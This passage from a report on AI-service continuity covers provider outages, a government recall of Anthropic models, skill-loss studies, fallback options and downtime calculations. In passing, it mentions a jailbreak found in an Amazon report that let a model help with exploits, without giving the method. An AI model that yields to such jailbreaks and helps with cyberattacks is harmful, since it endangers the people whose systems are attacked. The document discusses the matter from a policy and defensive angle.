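Outages are much more common than government orders. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected reports of disruptions at 17 AI companies between January 2025 and October 2026, and counted those that affected programmers and lasted from one hour to a day. Anthropic had 303, lasting 838 hours in total, and OpenAI had 175, lasting 887 hours. Each total is a little over 5% of the period. Many incidents affected only one function or some customers, so the companies' models were not completely down for all that time.

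The most common cause companies gave was a failure at a cloud provider they relied on (27%), followed by mistakes in updates or settings (20%) and too much demand (19%). These shares are uncertain because 95% of status reports gave no cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which covers incidents at Microsoft, also found that infrastructure was the main cause.

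A national regulator can block a service too. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023.

Other cut-offs start with a dispute between the supplier and the customer. OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy over the behaviour of its teddy bear. According to Bove, the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A supplier's acceptable-use rules are therefore worth reading before a company builds anything important on the supplier's model.

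An AI company could also run out of money and shut down its service with little warning, as Insteon did. Insteon's customers could still use their wall switches, but an AI company's customers would have no comparable backup.

### Finding out which tasks would stop

A company can measure its dependence by listing every task that uses a hosted model, directly or indirectly, and then turning the model off for a day. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents for requests to the suspended models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Some software adopts a provider's latest model automatically, so a company may have been using Fable without choosing it.

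Turning the model off reveals problems that a list can miss. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. One participant stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Another gave up organising information, and an English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took so long. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a programming assignment that week. Some participants asked colleagues for help instead and found them more useful than the chatbot.

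The participants were few, young and chosen partly for their reliance on AI, so the study cannot show how an ordinary office would cope. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, so people's own estimates of this are unreliable.

The most important distinction is between software that calls a model while it runs and software that a model only helped to write. Wu compared the two using automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records when people release new programs and when existing ones trade. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and an estimated 123% three days later, possibly because people were finishing delayed work, though the rise could be chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below normal.

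Trading programs already in use kept running as usual. They don't call a hosted language model to make trades, because they have to act within milliseconds and the model takes seconds to answer. If a company's staff use AI only to write software, an outage delays new versions, but the existing software keeps running. A customer service chatbot that relies on the same model stops working immediately.

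People who use ChatGPT to choose investments also trade less when it fails. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) estimates that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. A study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), found that share prices also moved less, which is consistent with fewer well-informed trades. These figures measure investors' use of ChatGPT rather than harm from outages, since an investor who waits an hour for it to return may lose nothing or even avoid a bad trade.

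### Timing the switch and looking for shared causes

A company also needs to know how long it would take to change models. The simplest way to find out is to run a drill on a test copy of the system. Someone disables the main model without warning, and a colleague records when staff notice, when the substitute starts and when its answers are good enough to use. Changing a model's name may take minutes, but getting approval for the new one can take days. Greenberg Traurig warns that a replacement may need its own review because of promises to customers, rules on where data may go or industry requirements. A company can do that review in advance.

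Two substitutes are much less useful if the same event can disable both. Buying Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have protected a customer from a failure at one cloud, but not from the June order, which removed the model from all three.

A second American provider offered customers only partial protection. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Customers who wanted the newest American models therefore faced restrictions at two competing companies in the same month, though both companies' older models remained available.

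Such an order would not directly apply to a European provider, but that provider may rent computers from an American company. Chandler mentions that the British AI lab Ineffable Intelligence had just agreed to use Google Cloud. Providers can also share a service that carries traffic between them and their users. An outage at one such service, Cloudflare, disrupted ChatGPT and many other websites in November 2025.

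For each pair of suppliers, a customer can check whether the two share a cloud, a government, a login service or a company that routes requests between models. Customers can rarely eliminate every overlap. Warner advises European businesses to reduce their most critical dependencies first, which is more realistic than avoiding American technology altogether.

### Can staff still do the work?

People can fall back on manual work only if they remember how to do it. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

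*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched the tool on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Working without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before it arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

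Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it was real, about six in 100 patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might instead have changed their habits.

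A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

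| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end. A small decline is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which is outside that range, but the two studies measured different outcomes and tested different tools. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

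The Norwegian trial is better evidence than the Polish study of what happens when AI disappears, because it removed the tool and then measured the result. The Polish study is still a good reason to check for loss of skill. Together they suggest that such loss is possible but not inevitable.

People can also remember what they learn from AI. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

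Studies of how Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban affected programmers had conflicting results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, were less likely to release software for the first two working days, then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that beginners' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while experienced programmers saw no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), however, found that less experienced users briefly produced more during the ban. These results are mainly of historical interest because programmers in 2023 used ChatGPT mostly for short pieces of code. Today's AI agents can do a whole task, so losing one leaves much more for a person to do.

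A company can test its staff the way the Polish centres tested their doctors, by having a few people work without AI on randomly chosen days. If their results get worse over several months, they need more practice. The company can also use these days to find steps that nobody has written instructions for because the model always handled them.

### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Still works when | Fails when | Preparation |
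|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | The provider withdraws only the newest model | The provider's whole service fails, or it closes the customer's account | Test the older model, and watch its retirement date |
| Second provider | One provider fails or cuts the customer off | Both depend on the thing that failed | Open an account, adapt the prompts and test regularly |
| Open-weight model run locally | Every outside provider is unavailable | The customer's hardware or software breaks | Buy hardware, install the model and maintain it |
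| Manual work | No model is available | There are too few staff, or they are out of practice | Write instructions and practise |

An older model from the same provider is the easiest to switch to, because it uses the same account and much the same software. Switching to one would have solved most customers' problems in June 2026, but it doesn't help in an ordinary outage that affects all of the provider's models.

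Keeping a second provider ready costs little in request fees. A short request to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 1.4 cents, so sending 20 test requests every day would cost about $100 a year. Staff time costs more, because staff have to prepare prompts and collect test results for each model separately. A customer that sends a small share of its real work to the second provider finds problems sooner than one that leaves the account unused.

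A local model offers the most independence, and a modest one no longer needs a data centre. Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. A model of that size takes up 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, or about 14 at half a byte, with some loss of precision. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter and usually needs a server with several specialised chips, so few companies would buy that hardware just as a reserve.

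The customer also becomes responsible for everything a provider normally does. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-weight models reported, and attributed the main problems to the complexity of installing, configuring and running the models rather than to flaws in the models. Someone who downloads a model for emergencies and never runs it may not discover these problems until an emergency.

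The performance gap between a fallback model and the model it replaces depends on the task. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's exploit test, its small Haiku model succeeded, as Fable had, but the gap could be large on a long programming project. A customer can use its own test set to decide which tasks each fallback can handle, because a model that sorts letters well enough may still be unfit to draft a contract.

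### Working out the hours and the backlog

Suppose a provider is available 99.5% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so its customers are without it for about 44. If a customer adds a second provider with the same record, the time when neither works is:

hours without a model = 8,760 × [s × 0.005 + ((1 − s) × 0.005)²]

Here s is the fraction of each provider's downtime that comes from a shared cause and stops both at once. The first term in the brackets is that shared downtime, and the second is the chance that both are down at the same time for separate reasons.

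If the failures are independent, s is 0 and the answer is 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime is shared, the answer is more than four and a half hours. Almost all of that comes from the shared cause, so a third provider with the same weakness would hardly help.

This assumes an instant switch. In Wu's data, Anthropic's disruptions lasted 2.8 hours on average, so 44 hours of downtime would mean about 16 outages. If staff need 15 minutes to notice each one and change models, they lose another three and a half hours a year. Switching automatically could save nearly all of that time.

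| Arrangement | Time a year without a working model |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers, independent failures, instant switch | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared, instant switch | 4.6 hours |
| The same two providers, 15 minutes to switch | About 8 hours |

The suspension of Fable lasted about 18 days, or 432 hours, which is nearly ten years' worth of the single provider's ordinary downtime. Uptime figures do not include such suspensions, and there have been too few to estimate how often they happen. If the chance of one were one in ten each year, it would add 43 hours to average yearly downtime, as much as all the ordinary outages combined. That average would be misleading, because a business that can survive 16 short interruptions may not survive one that lasts 18 days.

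Three people in a hypothetical office must answer 400 letters a day. With AI, each letter takes three minutes, so they could answer 480 in their combined 24 working hours. By hand, each takes nine minutes, so they could answer only 160. After a three-hour outage they would be 90 letters behind, and they would catch up in a little more than a day.

The June suspension covered 12 working days. Without a fallback, the office would fall 240 letters further behind each day and finish with a backlog of 2,880. Once the model returned, staff could clear 80 extra letters a day, so catching up would take another 36 working days, more than seven weeks.

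Suppose an older model drafts the letters instead, and 85% of its drafts are correct, compared with 90% for the new one. The office makes 20 more mistakes a day, or 240 over the suspension. If the mistakes are minor, that is far better than a backlog of 2,880 letters. If a mistake could lead to someone losing their home, staff should answer those letters by hand. They have time to answer 160 a day, which is enough as long as the office has decided in advance which letters matter most.

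### Continuity and the power to recall a model

The ability to withdraw a model quickly also protects people. If a hosted model turns out to help people attack hospitals or power grids, its provider can stop everyone from using it the same day. The provider should not give two months' notice in that case, because attackers would then know how long they could keep using the model.

Officials who first read the Amazon report could not be sure what else the jailbreak might make possible. They may reasonably have thought that going a few weeks without a new model was better than risking a serious attack. Anthropic itself agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

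This recall is harder to defend. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have got the same help from models that stayed online. People who protect computer systems also lost a useful tool. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that about 100 security leaders wanted the government to reverse the order for this reason and saw a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, filling the gap.

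A narrower recall might have achieved as much with less disruption. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on the new filter, leaving Fable available for other tasks. That would have interrupted some programmers, but not someone using the model to translate a report. The government took a more selective approach when it let certain organisations have Mythos back first. Checking every user's nationality would also have avoided a global shutdown, but millions of people would have had to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

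Nobody can recall an open-weight model in this way once people have downloaded it. That makes it a dependable fallback, but it also means that publishing a very dangerous one would be reckless. A fallback only has to be good enough for the tasks that can't wait, which reduces the conflict between these two concerns. The office in the example could use a modest local model for its letters, while the most capable models stay on servers where their providers can turn them off.

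Some customers, including the security teams that used Mythos, need the most capable model. The government could decide before an emergency which of them may keep access during a recall and under what supervision. In June, the government took two weeks to decide this.
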